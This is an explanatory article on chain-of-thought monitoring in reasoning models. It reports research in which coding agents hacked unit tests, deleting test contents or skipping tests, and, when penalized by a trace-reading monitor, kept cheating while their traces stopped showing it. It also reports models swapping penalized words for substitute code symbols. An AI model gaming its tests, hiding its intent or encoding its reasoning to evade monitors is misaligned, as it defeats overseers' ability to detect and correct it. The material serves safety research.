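# How a language model's chain of thought takes on roles it was not designed for when training puts pressure on it

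## What a chain of thought is for, and how training can give it other uses

A chain of thought is the text that a language model writes between a prompt and its answer or action. A single instance of this text is called a trace. If someone asks for the sum of the first hundred odd numbers, the model may write that the sum of the first n odd numbers is n squared, that n is 100, and that 100 squared is 10,000 before giving its answer. A trace for a short question may take three lines. When a model works as an agent, such as by repairing a faulty program, its traces can run to many pages, with commands and their results in between.

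A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. In 2022, several groups showed that models solve more reasoning problems when the prompt asks for intermediate steps or gives examples of them. Reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in 2024, don't need such a prompt because their developers use reinforcement learning to train them to write long chains of thought before they answer.

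Developers want models to write a chain of thought because it improves the answers. Safety researchers became interested in it because it often shows in plain English what a model is about to do, while someone can still stop it. Whether it keeps showing this depends on how training changes the text.

### Why written steps help a model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. The model runs through the stack once for each new token, from bottom to top. A layer can use what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, but information can return to the lower layers only as a written token, which the model reads in at the bottom on the next step. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in the position paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the chain of thought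 somewhere, so the text serves as working memory.

Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. A model that must name the final cup at once has to track all the swaps within its layers, and a long enough list will exceed what those layers can compute. A model that writes "now under cup 3" after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) gives the general result that depth limits the number of serial steps a transformer can take without a chain of thought, and that writing T steps raises this number to T. The proof that a chain of thought makes this difference relies on well-known but unproven conjectures in complexity theory. In the paper's experiments, transformers without written steps either needed a very large number of layers for such tasks or failed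 at them.

Very short traces add little to what a transformer can compute. According to *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), a transformer still can't decide whether one point in a directed network can be reached from another if its number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. It does gain power when the number of steps grows in proportion to the input's length. These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights and do not establish that a particular trained model uses its trace in this way.

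A chain of thought may also leave out some of the steps. *Galactica* (2022), a report on a language model for science, points out that people write down the main steps of an argument and do the smaller ones in their heads, which leaves gaps in much of the step-by-step reasoning on the internet. A model that learns from such text is likely to leave gaps too, even without any pressure to hide anything.

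### How reward shapes a trace

In reinforcement learning, developers collect tasks whose results a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. The model attempts each task several times, producing a trace and an answer each time. A grader gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a correct result and 0 for anything else. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, to make attempts like the rewarded ones more likely. A reward that depends only on the final result is called an outcome reward.

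The usual methods build on the policy-gradient rule. In words, it makes every token of an attempt more or less likely in proportion to the reward that followed. As a formula:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; (R-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ to y_T are the tokens the model wrote, including both the trace and the answer. The term π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model, with weights θ, gave to token y_t after the text before it. The gradient ∇_θ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more probable. R is the reward, and the baseline b is often the average reward over all attempts at the same task, so an attempt counts as good or bad relative to the others.

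Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The baseline is 0.25, so every token of a successful attempt gets the multiplier +0.75, including tokens in the decisive step, in a false start that the model later corrected and in a remark that led nowhere. Every token of a failed attempt gets −0.25. A single update therefore doesn't distinguish the tokens that helped from the others in the same attempt. Over many thousands of attempts, though, the updates to a phrase that makes no difference to the reward roughly cancel out. Training makes text more likely when, at that point in the attempt, it tends to precede a higher reward than the alternatives do.

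Training reinforces lines in a chain of thought that raise the reward, regardless of why they raise it. A line such as "check the sign of the second term" may raise the reward because it leads to a better answer. If the grader also sees the chain of thought, a line that makes shoddy work look careful may raise the reward too, and training reinforces it in the same way.

Fewer such effects are possible when the grader sees only the answer. Korbak and colleagues describe the traces of reasoning models as latent variables, intermediate quantities that training treats much like activations, the numbers passed between layers. Nobody grades the traces, and they contribute by leading to a good final answer. They can therefore contain things that training discourages in the answer, such as an intention to cheat. The steps an ordinary chat model writes when prompted to reason deserve less trust, because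 they are part of its output and come under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless. However, an outcome reward does not favor a readable trace over an unreadable one that works equally well.

### Why people could read the traces

Before any reinforcement learning, a model is pretrained to predict a vast quantity of human writing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues explain how this keeps traces readable. A trace affects the model's output by changing which continuations are probable, and the model learned those probabilities from human text. In their example, a coding agent can either write a real fix or make the tests pass trivially. Once the agent has written that the task seems hard and that it could skip some tests, the trivial route is probably a more natural continuation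 than the real fix. Words in the trace influence the model roughly according to their ordinary meanings, so the words that reward reinforces are likely to include ordinary, relevant ones.

Korbak and colleagues argue that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks, and that by default people can understand what it writes there. The first claim follows from the architecture. The second is an observation about models with a certain training history, and a model could in principle use its tokens with entirely different meanings. The argument also does not rule out a chain of thought that contains only harmless reasoning while the incriminating part happens in the activations.

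The same paper also distinguishes cases where a model must reason in text to succeed at a task from cases where it merely tends to. An agent that spends hours planning an undetected theft of its own weights probably needs written notes. An agent that deletes an inconvenient test does not need them, though it may well announce the deletion. Monitoring benefits in both cases, but training can remove the announcement without lowering the agent's reward. Removing notes that the task requires does lower reward, which gives some protection to the information in the notes but not to their readability.

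Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much of the success of monitoring so far came from models needing to write out their reasoning and how much from their tendency to do so. They also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. A model's no-CoT capability is how hard a problem it can solve without writing a chain of thought. As this capability grows, fewer tasks require the model to write one.

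A change of architecture could remove the need for a model to write out its reasoning. Researchers have experimented with latent reasoning, in which a model takes further steps using vectors of numbers without turning them into words. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed that companies work with outside evaluators to produce verified reports on the "opaque serial depth" of their near-frontier models. This is roughly the largest number of steps in a row that a model can take without passing through readable text.

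### Faithfulness, legibility and monitorability

Faithfulness is the extent to which a trace contains the considerations that determined the answer. Legibility is how well a given reader can understand the trace. A monitor is a second model, or a person, that reads traces, actions or both to detect misbehavior. Monitorability is how well a monitor can predict a given property of a model's behavior from what it reads.

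Baker and colleagues argue that monitorability is what matters in practice. Faithfulness in its usual sense, an accurate representation of the reasoning behind a prediction, is a very strict demand that probably only the full set of activations could meet. It is also hard to apply because nobody has the true reasoning process to compare against, so researchers use proxies, such as altering a trace and checking whether the answer changes. A model affects the world through its actions and outputs, and evaluators can label these directly, for example by recording whether an agent edited the tests.

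In a narrower sense of faithfulness, a chain of thought is faithful with respect to one property of the output if it contains all the information relevant to predicting that property. A chain of thought that omits half the arithmetic but mentions a plan to edit the tests can be faithful with respect to cheating. It must also be legible to the monitor. If it is in French and the monitor can process only English, monitoring fails.

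When a monitor fails to predict a property from a trace, it can be hard to tell whether the trace lacks the information or the monitor can't read it. If some monitor predicts the property accurately, the trace must contain the information and that monitor must be able to read it. If another monitor fails on the same trace, the information is there but that monitor can't read it. But if every monitor fails, the information may be absent or in a form that no available monitor can read, and further failures can't show which.

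The argument for putting monitorability first seems right for an overseer who has to decide whether to block an action, but it is weaker in two other situations. The first is when a model has not yet done anything misaligned, so evaluators have no action to label. Baker and colleagues say that an "evil" thought should not matter unless it eventually affects an output, yet Korbak and colleagues value traces partly because they can give evidence of a model's goals before any misaligned action has occurred. The second is when someone wants to know whether a monitor will still work after further training. A trace can predict behavior without contributing to it, which is enough for a monitor in use today, but a remark the task does not depend on can disappear during training without lowering the reward.

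The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) defines monitorability more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it functions as intended, from its actions, outputs and other available evidence. Under this definition, the trace is one source of evidence among several. In its pre-release tests of frontier models, the institute has also tracked the properties that monitorability depends on. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

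### Scoring a monitor

If an agent cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and a monitor flags 90 of them, the monitor's recall, the share of actual cases that it flags, is 0.9. If it also wrongly flags 180 of the 900 honest runs, its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 90 out of 270, or one third. If the agent instead cheats in 500 of the 1,000 runs, and the monitor flags cheating and honest runs at the same rates as before, it flags 450 cheating runs and 100 honest ones. Recall is still 0.9, but precision rises to 0.82, only because the agent cheats more often.

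That is a problem when comparing two models, or one model at two stages of training, because they will differ in how often they misbehave. Accuracy and F1, a common score that combines precision with recall, have the same defect. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, also from OpenAI) therefore uses a score called g-mean², which is the true positive rate, or recall, multiplied by the true negative rate. The true negative rate is the share of honest runs that the monitor does not flag. In both versions of the example, recall is 0.9 and the true negative rate is 0.8, so the score is 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags runs by coin toss scores 0.25. The g-mean itself is the square root of the product. Guan and colleagues square it to penalize failures more sharply, and because the result is close to recall when false alarms are rare, which makes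 it easy to interpret.

The score can rise because the model's traces have become clearer or because the monitor has become better at interpreting them, so comparing models requires using the same monitor. Guan and colleagues mostly use GPT-5 Thinking at high reasoning effort as the monitor. They also vary whether the monitor receives only the trace, only the actions and final answer, or everything.

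A monitor with a high g-mean² can still be impractical. If one run in 10,000 involves cheating, a monitor with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.99 has a g-mean² of 0.89 but raises about a hundred false alarms for every real case. How much this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Korbak and colleagues note that even a monitor with many false positives can be useful when drawing another sample from the model takes little compute.

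Any such score requires knowing what the model really did, which Guan and colleagues establish in three ways. In intervention tests, they change something in the prompt or environment, such as adding a hint, measure whether the model's behavior shifts, and check whether the monitor can find the influence. These tests need an adapted version of g-mean². Process tests use problems with only a few possible solution routes, so a correct answer implies that the model took one of them. Outcome-property tests use situations where the behavior can be inferred from the result. For example, if a coding task is impossible but the tests pass, the model must have subverted them. Across the suite, longer traces generally went with higher scores. This fits the idea that longer traces contain more of the reasoning, but a longer text also gives a monitor more places to find a clue.

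### Direct and indirect pressure

Optimization pressure is any part of training that makes some traces more likely because of the reward that followed them. The pressure is direct when the reward is computed from the chain of thought itself. For example, a developer might penalize offensive content in traces, reward valid intermediate steps, or require a certain style. Baker and colleagues studied direct pressure by rewarding a coding agent for traces that a monitor did not flag. Direct pressure can also be unintentional. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) includes accidental leakage of traces into grading among the known threats.

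Length penalties are a borderline case. Korbak and colleagues class them as direct supervision, while Baker and colleagues place them among the subtler, implicit pressures. They count as direct here because they are computed from the trace, even though they measure only its length.

Developers have legitimate reasons for applying direct pressure. Tokens cost money, so developers may want shorter traces. Traces shown to users must comply with usage policies, though Baker and colleagues suggest that a second model could write a summary for users, so that the original wouldn't have to be trained to comply. Process supervision, which grades the reasoning steps as well as the answer, may also produce safer reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, says in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that process supervision may turn out to be the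 correct approach even if it makes traces less monitorable.

Rewards and training text can put indirect pressure on the chain of thought even when it is not graded. The simplest example is outcome reward, which favors whatever text leads to rewarded results. Training on answers can also affect the chain of thought because the same network writes both. An update that makes answers more polite or cautious also changes how the network writes its chain of thought, which can become more polite or cautious too. If human raters see a chain of thought, or a summary of it, while choosing between two answers, it may sway their choice. A reward model trained on those choices can then pass the preference on to later training in which no grader sees a chain of thought.

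Developers can also put pressure on the chain of thought indirectly. Baker and colleagues used their monitor to find flaws in training environments, which they then repaired. Exploits that the monitor noticed stopped earning reward, but any that left no mark in the trace would have kept earning it, so over repeated rounds of repair, training could favor these hidden exploits. Baker and colleagues call this pressure very slight and had found no empirical evidence of the effect. They also point to the example texts that some developers train a model on before reinforcement learning begins. If the traces in those examples are hard to monitor, later rewards could reinforce that style.

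### The roles a trace can have

Traces are worth writing because the model uses them for computation. The text holds intermediate results that later steps use, and it is load-bearing, meaning that the model would do worse without it. A trace can also have other roles. It is a record if it reports considerations that went into the answer, whether or not the model needed to write them down. It is a justification if it gives reasons for an answer the model reached some other way. It is a signal to a grader if its wording raises the reward by affecting whoever or whatever scores the attempt. It is a code if it carries reasoning in words or symbols whose meaning an ordinary reader would miss.

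Reading a chain of thought is often not enough to distinguish these uses. A record and a justification may be identical word for word, since the difference lies in how the model arrived at the answer. Experimenters can learn more by changing the text. Deleting a passage the model relies on lowers performance, while deleting a justification written after the fact should not change the answer. A paraphrase that preserves the ordinary meaning should do little damage to a calculation in plain English but may destroy a code. To detect a signal to a grader, an experimenter can hold the answer fixed, change the trace that the grader sees and compare the rewards.

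A single sentence can also serve more than one role. "I will now run the full test suite" may lead an agent to run the tests, and it may also raise its score from a grader that reads the trace. Deleting the sentence would then lower the reward for both reasons.

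## Rewarding a coding agent for reasoning that does not alarm a monitor

While OpenAI was training a reasoning model in the same class as o1 and o3-mini, Baker and colleagues used GPT-4o, an earlier and weaker chat model, to monitor its chain of thought with a simple prompt. The chain of thought revealed most of the cheating in that training run. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded a different agent for chains of thought that did not set off the monitor. That agent kept cheating, but its chain of thought stopped showing it.

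### Monitoring a frontier model during training

In each task, the agent received a partly finished code repository and instructions to make all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that check whether pieces of code behave as they should. The agent alternated between writing chain of thought and acting, for example by opening a file, editing it or running a command.

During the run, the agent found two ways to get credit while skipping tests, both of which worked in nearly all the training environments. The chart of the run in OpenAI's post about the study, *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), shows a large spike in hacking for each. OpenAI's staff noticed each hack and patched the bugs that allowed it, and the hacking rate then fell sharply.

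Baker and colleagues compared two versions of the monitor on these hacks. The version that saw only the agent's actions and final output caught 60% of them, while the version that also saw the chain of thought caught 95%. OpenAI's chart shows that only a very small share of the hacks were caught by the first version alone.

The gap probably exists because actions are often ambiguous. An agent that changes a test file may be repairing a faulty test or avoiding a hard problem, and a monitor that sees only the change must work out which. The agent often made its intent clear by writing in its chain of thought that it would skip the tests. OpenAI expects the gap to widen as agents do more complex work, because a planted bug in 10,000 lines of new code is very hard to find from the code alone.

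The recall figures apply to two simple hacks that worked almost everywhere, and the monitor may do worse on rarer or subtler ones. OpenAI's chart also leaves out any hack that neither of the two monitors detected.

### Adding the monitor to the reward

A developer with such a monitor will naturally want to use it in training, withholding reward when it detects cheating. Baker and colleagues tried this with an agent that was not a frontier model, on coding tasks where it could edit the unit tests it had to pass. Cheating meant subverting the tests so that they passed, for example by deleting a test's contents, without solving the problem.

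They first trained a baseline agent with a reward for passing the tests and nothing else. It learned to cheat and stayed open about it in its traces, so the monitor's recall came close to 1. They then trained an agent whose reward also depended on the monitor. In simplified form, the new reward was

$$R = P\,(1 - M)$$

where P is 1 if the tests pass and 0 otherwise, and M is 1 if the monitor flags the chain of thought and 0 otherwise. An attempt had to pass the tests and leave the monitor quiet to earn anything. Because the policy-gradient rule reinforces every token of a rewarded attempt, this is direct pressure on the trace. The monitor in this experiment read only the chain of thought and did not see what the agent did.

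The penalized agent produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor's recall fell to nearly zero. Baker and colleagues call this obfuscated reward hacking.

Reinforcement learning in general probably did not cause the drop, because the baseline agent had the same opportunities to cheat and its traces still showed the cheating. The undetected cheating also can't just be cheating that the monitor was already missing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the baseline agent cheats in 800 of 1,000 attempts and the monitor catches 98% of these, so 16 escape. The penalized agent cheats in only 300 attempts, but the monitor catches 2% of them, so 294 escape. Undetected cheating has grown about eighteenfold even though total cheating has fallen by more than half.

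OpenAI's post includes an example from each agent. In its trace, the baseline agent proposes a setting that skips every test, on the grounds that a tool the tests need does not exist yet, and writes that the setting should work. It then adds the setting. The penalized agent starts its trace by writing that nothing is problematic. It considers several possible sources of the fault, settles on a plausible one, and ends with the idea of either fixing the program or adapting the test to it. It then removes the line stating the expected result and leaves a comment that the value may vary.

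Much of the penalized agent's trace reads like ordinary debugging. The test comes up only in half a sentence, as one of two options, and programmers do sometimes find that the test is wrong and the program right. The trace contains no statement that the agent will give up on the fix and disable the check. The opening remark sounds reassuring, but a single example can't show whether such remarks helped prevent the monitor from flagging traces or just appeared in traces that went unflagged for other reasons.

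The measurements support the claim that training made traces without an admission more likely, including in attempts that went on to cheat. OpenAI goes further and describes the agent as having learned to hide its intent. But training could produce the same change even if the agent didn't know about the monitor or want to deceive it. If some attempts happen to cheat without an admission in the trace, they keep their reward while those with an admission lose theirs, so training makes the former more common. The result for someone who relies on the monitor is the same whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

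### Why the changed reward favors a silent hack

To see how this selection can work, suppose an agent does one of three things on a certain kind of task. It may attempt a genuine fix, which passes the tests 20% of the time. It may write that it will tamper with the tests and then do so (a candid hack). Or it may tamper with them without writing about it (a silent hack). Both hacks always pass. The monitor flags 95% of candid hacks, 5% of silent hacks and no genuine attempts.

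| Behavior | Passes the tests | Monitor flags it | Average reward for passing | Average reward for passing unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine fix | 20% | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Candid hack | 100% | 95% | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| Silent hack | 100% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.95 |

When the reward depends only on passing the tests, the candid hack and the silent hack earn the same, so training favors neither. The agent will mostly write whatever reasoning it tends to produce, which is often the plan it is about to carry out. Once the reward also depends on not alarming the monitor, the candid hack earns less than an honest attempt, and the silent hack earns far more than either.

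Training need not go straight to the silent hack. Let g, c and s be the shares of attempts that are genuine fixes, candid hacks and silent hacks. A behavior becomes more common when its reward is above the average over all attempts. For genuine fixes, the difference from the average is

$$0.20 - (0.20g + 0.05c + 0.95s) = 0.15c - 0.75s$$

because the three shares add up to 1. Genuine fixes therefore gain ground as long as candid hacks are more than five times as common as silent ones. If the agent starts with 49% candid hacks and 1% silent ones, everything a developer can see improves at first: alarms become rarer and genuine fixes become more common. The silent hacks grow fastest of all, but from such a small base that they hardly affect the totals. Once there is more than one silent hack for every five candid ones, genuine fixes begin to lose ground too.

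The example leaves out that an agent also gets better at its tasks. As its genuine fixes succeed more often, the advantage of the silent hack shrinks, and the hack becomes the worse choice on tasks that the agent solves more than 95% of the time. This may partly explain why the penalized agent in the experiment still produced more genuine solutions than the baseline agent. A genuine attempt would also be the best choice, even with a success rate of one in five, if the monitor caught silent hacks as often as candid ones, because each kind of hack would then earn only 0.05.

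An independent coding experiment supports the part of this reasoning about incentives. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on programming problems where it could replace the function that ran the tests. They simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its errors at random. With this monitor, the expected reward was 0.8 for hacking and about 1.25 for trying to solve the problem, based on the model's solve rate of about 35% at the point when hacking usually began. The model's abilities after training were consistent with this comparison.

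Wong and colleagues also varied the difficulty of the problems in runs without a monitor. When the model could initially solve 20% of the problems, it ended up hacking in every run. When it could initially solve 49%, it ended up hacking in 60% of runs, and the hacking began about 70 training steps later on average. The model wrote no chain of thought in any of these runs, so they are evidence about when hacking is advantageous, but not about what happens to the chain of thought.

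Their simulated monitors also help explain why a recall close to 1 gave Baker and colleagues so little protection. Simulated monitors with random errors, some right only 70% of the time, did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. When errors are random, every kind of cheating is equally likely to escape detection, so training doesn't favor any one kind. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern. Baker and colleagues' monitor tended to miss cheating that the trace did not mention. This did little harm while the agent nearly always mentioned its cheating, so the high recall depended as much on that habit in the baseline agent as on the monitor's skill.

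### Filtering attempts instead of training on them

Baker and colleagues compared the penalty with rejection sampling, which used the same monitor. The monitor reads the chain of thought from each attempt, and if it raises an alarm, the agent starts again, up to 32 samples. The monitor only selects which attempt to keep and does not influence the agent's weights.

Because the baseline agent's traces openly showed its cheating, the filter removed most of it, and the share of genuine solutions rose well above the penalized agent's. The penalized agent gained little from the same filter because the monitor no longer detected its cheating. On these tasks, it was therefore better not to penalize the traces and to use the monitor afterwards to filter solutions.

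The drawback is the extra compute. If the monitor flags a share q of all attempts, the agent needs about 1/(1 − q) attempts on average before one gets through. An agent that is flagged nine times in ten needs about ten attempts per task, and with a limit of 32 it will still fail to get one through in about 3% of tasks. A developer would need this extra compute for every task in deployment, whereas training against the monitor takes extra compute only once.

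The penalized agent turned to hidden cheating about a quarter of the way into training. Until then, the penalty had worked roughly as intended. OpenAI's post says that light pressure can produce a more capable and better aligned model, but that in practice it will be hard to measure when a model begins to hide its intent. This makes it hard for a developer to know when to stop. Baker and colleagues could see the change because they knew which attempts had cheated. A developer who relies on the monitor sees fewer alarms whether the agent has stopped cheating or only stopped writing about it.

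Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, show that a monitor that raises no alarm can be weak evidence of good behavior. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on short programming problems with one visible test each, then checked its code with held-out tests that did not affect the reward. Six runs used a penalty based on an estimate of how early in the reasoning trace the model had settled on its final answer, because a model that only writes code to satisfy the visible test can settle on it at once. At the end of training, the median penalty score was zero in all six runs, but the share of attempts that passed the visible test and failed a held-out one was between 9% and 16% in three runs and between 88% and 94% in the other three.

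Runs with the same penalty differed only in their random seed, so a developer could not have predicted from the settings which kind of run to expect. Six runs of one small model can't show how often this happens, and the penalty measured something other than admissions of cheating. But the runs do show that the training score can look equally good whether the model hacks a little or almost all the time. Zhou and Tao conclude that a developer needs to check behavior with something outside the training loop, such as the held-out tests in their study.

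That is sound advice where such tests exist, but a developer who can reliably tell cheating from honest work could put that check directly into the reward. Monitors that read the chain of thought are most useful for tasks that have no reliable check, which are also the tasks where a developer would find it hardest to notice that the monitor has stopped working.

The advantage of rejection sampling also depends on keeping the monitor out of training. If a developer trains the agent on the attempts that pass the filter, the monitor again affects which traces become more likely. Wong and colleagues tried a version of this by dropping flagged attempts from training instead of penalizing them. With a language model as the judge, this worked no better than the penalty.

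### How far the result reaches

The hacks in the experiment were simple enough to carry out without a written plan. The baseline agent therefore wrote about them openly because of what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud, and the experiment shows that a penalty can remove such text. It does not show that an agent could carry out a long, complicated scheme without notes. Because the agent did not need notes for these hacks, the experiment also does not show whether an agent would learn to disguise notes that it needs.

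The monitor's restricted input matters just as much. In the frontier training run, the monitor was given both the agent's actions and its chain of thought, but in the experiment it was given only the chain of thought, because the researchers wanted to study that kind of supervision in isolation. OpenAI says the penalized agent could hack as it did only because the monitor had no access to its actions. Anyone who reads the edit in OpenAI's example can see that it removes a check. The experiment is best understood as a model of tasks where the actions are too long or too complicated to judge, so the monitor has to rely on what the agent writes about them.

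Tests by Wong and colleagues suggest that penalizing flagged attempts is not safe even when the monitor sees everything, at least for small models and ordinary monitors. Their judge read the model's entire output, including code, and most of the runs with a penalty still ended in hacking. The model learned to evade the monitors it trained against, and this partly carried over to judges not used in training. More capable judges were harder to evade. In their tests, a penalty had to be a large part of the reward to suppress hacking at all, but a large penalty made evasion a bigger part of what the model learned.

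Training against a monitor can also produce an honest model instead of one that hides its cheating. Zhou and Tao describe earlier experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues with monitors that read activations. Some of those runs produced honest models when the monitor's penalty was strong enough and another penalty kept the model sufficiently close to its starting point. These experiments don't show whether the same combination would work for a monitor that reads the chain of thought, since text is far easier to change without changing behavior than the activations that produce the behavior. Baker and colleagues demonstrated hidden cheating under one set of conditions and did not set out to find which conditions lead to it.

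It is also hard to predict how a frontier model would differ from the agent in the experiment. A stronger model solves more tasks honestly, so by the arithmetic above it has less to gain from a hack. However, developers tend to train strong models on tasks that are hard for them, and OpenAI reports that its more capable models have become better at finding and exploiting flaws in their rewards. A stronger model can probably also do more without writing anything down. The observation from the frontier run doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because OpenAI used the monitor in that run to find bugs and did not put it into the reward.

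### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues use the term "monitorability tax" for what a developer gives up by keeping strong pressure off the chain of thought. In their experiment, the penalty led to more genuine solutions and less cheating. A developer who declines to use it loses that gain or has to get something better through rejection sampling. They recommend accepting this loss until people better understand how to detect or prevent obfuscation. In its post, OpenAI makes much the same recommendation to other developers of frontier reasoning models and advises extreme caution even with light supervision.

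OpenAI has since used the term for a slightly different trade-off. Its post on the work of Guan and colleagues, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), considers a developer choosing between a large model that reasons little and a smaller model that reasons for longer. The smaller model is nearly as capable, and its traces are easier to monitor. The tax is the additional computing and the small loss of capability. This version doesn't penalize the trace, but in both cases the developer accepts a worse or more expensive product in exchange for a trace that a monitor can use.

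A company under competitive pressure may be tempted to penalize reasoning that alarms the monitor. Rejection sampling is expensive when the monitor rejects many attempts, and the company can see the gain from a penalty in its own results but won't see the loss until something goes wrong. If the company shows traces to users, they might notice and report problems, but it would also have more reason to train away awkward reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that showing traces could create strong legal and reputational pressure to make the chain of thought look safe, though they decline to recommend for or against it.

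Developers may also have safety reasons to grade the reasoning, since this could help people supervise tasks whose results are difficult to evaluate. Korbak and colleagues say a developer might reasonably accept a model that is only slightly harder to monitor if grading its reasoning greatly improved its alignment. They also suggest that a developer whose model becomes harder to monitor during training could go back to an earlier version.

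OpenAI followed its own recommendation with the two open-weight models it released in August 2025. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), it put no direct optimization pressure on either model's chain of thought, partly so that other developers could build monitors for them. This leaves those developers with extra work. OpenAI warns in the model card that the traces can contain hallucinated content and language that does not meet its usual safety policies, and that developers should filter, moderate or summarize them before showing them to users.

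Leaving the trace out of the reward removes only some of the pressure on it. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that penalizing the output alone can also lead to traces that conceal bad behavior. But leaving the trace out does remove the pressure that Baker and colleagues tested, and a developer can do this without knowing how much of that pressure would have been safe. Applying a little of it is harder to justify, because the developer would have to weigh a gain in alignment against a loss of monitorability. Baker and colleagues could measure that loss in their experiment only because they already knew which attempts had cheated.

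## Penalizing particular words in the reasoning

Baker and colleagues' agent did not need to write about its cheating, so their experiment did not show what a model does when it is penalized for writing text that it needs for its answer. Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, studied this case by penalizing particular strings (sequences of characters) in the traces of small models. The models kept solving their tasks in much the same way, but replaced the penalized strings with others.

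### The tasks and the penalty

In one of the three tasks, the model got a list of instructions to flip a coin or leave it alone, and had to say which side ended up on top. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with 3 billion parameters, normally writes down the side after each instruction. The researchers penalized "Heads", "Tails", "H" and "T". A simple program searched the trace for these strings, so the penalty did not depend on what the trace meant.

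The companion post, *Can LLMs learn Steganographic Reasoning via RL?*, gives a reward equivalent to

$$R = A - \left(1 - e^{-0.075\,n}\right)$$

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and n is the number of penalized strings, with a single letter counting as 0.9. A trace with 40 penalized words loses 0.95. Removing one of the 40 recovers only 0.004, while removing the last one left recovers 0.07. The researchers chose this shape so that the last few removals would pay well.

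A model can also escape the penalty by writing no reasoning. Guessing between two sides then earns 0.5 on average, while a correct answer with ten penalized words in its trace earns 0.47. To keep the traces from shrinking to nothing, the researchers applied no penalty for the first 10 training steps. They then penalized the full words, and after step 20, when the traces had become more concise, they also penalized the single letters.

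Skaf and colleagues also gave the same model multiplication problems that it had to break into smaller steps, and penalized ways of writing "multiply". In the third task, they gave GenPRM-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, theory-of-mind questions, which ask what people in a short story know or believe. Here they penalized certain names.

### What the models wrote instead

In the multiplication task, the model kept switching to other ordinary ways of writing the same operation. When the researchers penalized only the asterisk, it used a word instead. When they penalized seven strings, it used a typesetting command. They then penalized about 70 synonyms suggested by ChatGPT, and it used a character that looks almost exactly like the asterisk. A person could have followed the calculation each time. In an additional logic task with invented words, the model misspelled the penalized word.

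The coin-flip task gave less obvious results. In most successful runs, the model replaced the names of the two sides with other letters, and in one it used look-alike characters that were not on the list. In many runs, it never found a substitute. With the final settings, the model learned both to solve the task and to avoid the penalty in only one of three runs with different random seeds.

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce a substitute that the model happens to write. After pretraining on human text, a model is already fairly likely to write a synonym for "multiply", but not an arbitrary letter for "heads". The companion post has some evidence that this low probability was the obstacle to learning. When the prompt suggested a pair of code words, the model learned to use them quickly and consistently. When the researchers mixed ready-made solutions into the training batches, the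 model learned faster as the share of those solutions rose. Without this help, the reward could stall even when changing a single letter to almost any other would have raised it.

Skaf and colleagues conclude that the penalty changed the strings the model wrote but not how it did the task. The multiplication traces support this well. The coin-flip traces are less clear because, in one trained model, a substitute seems to have meant "same side as before", a meaning none of the penalized strings had. That model had slightly changed its notation as well as its vocabulary.

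### Leaving a step out or writing it in another form

If a penalized word disappears and accuracy stays high, the model may have moved that step into its activations, or it may still be writing the step in a form the filter misses. To show that it is still writing the step, an experimenter needs a task the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. The new letters could have no effect on the answer if the model can track the coin internally, but if it can't, a high score means the text still carries the information.

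To test whether the model's answers depended on the letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of the trace themselves and let a trained model continue. The model answered 98% of the coin-flip questions correctly on its own, and also when they supplied only the label for the first flip. When they supplied both the label and one of the model's substitute symbols, accuracy fell to between 50% and 56%, depending on the symbol. Each figure comes from 320 samples. Some of the traces suggest that the model continued from the inserted symbol as if it were correct. This is good evidence that the model was using its substitutes, but the test covered only the coin-flip task.

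Accuracy fell only to about half, which is a little odd. A wrong side at the start reverses the final answer, so a model that always began from a wrong symbol and then made no mistakes would be wrong almost every time. Perhaps each inserted symbol was right for about half of the questions, or perhaps an unexpected symbol disrupted the model's reasoning and made its answers random. A cleaner test would insert the wrong symbol for each question and check whether the answer reverses.

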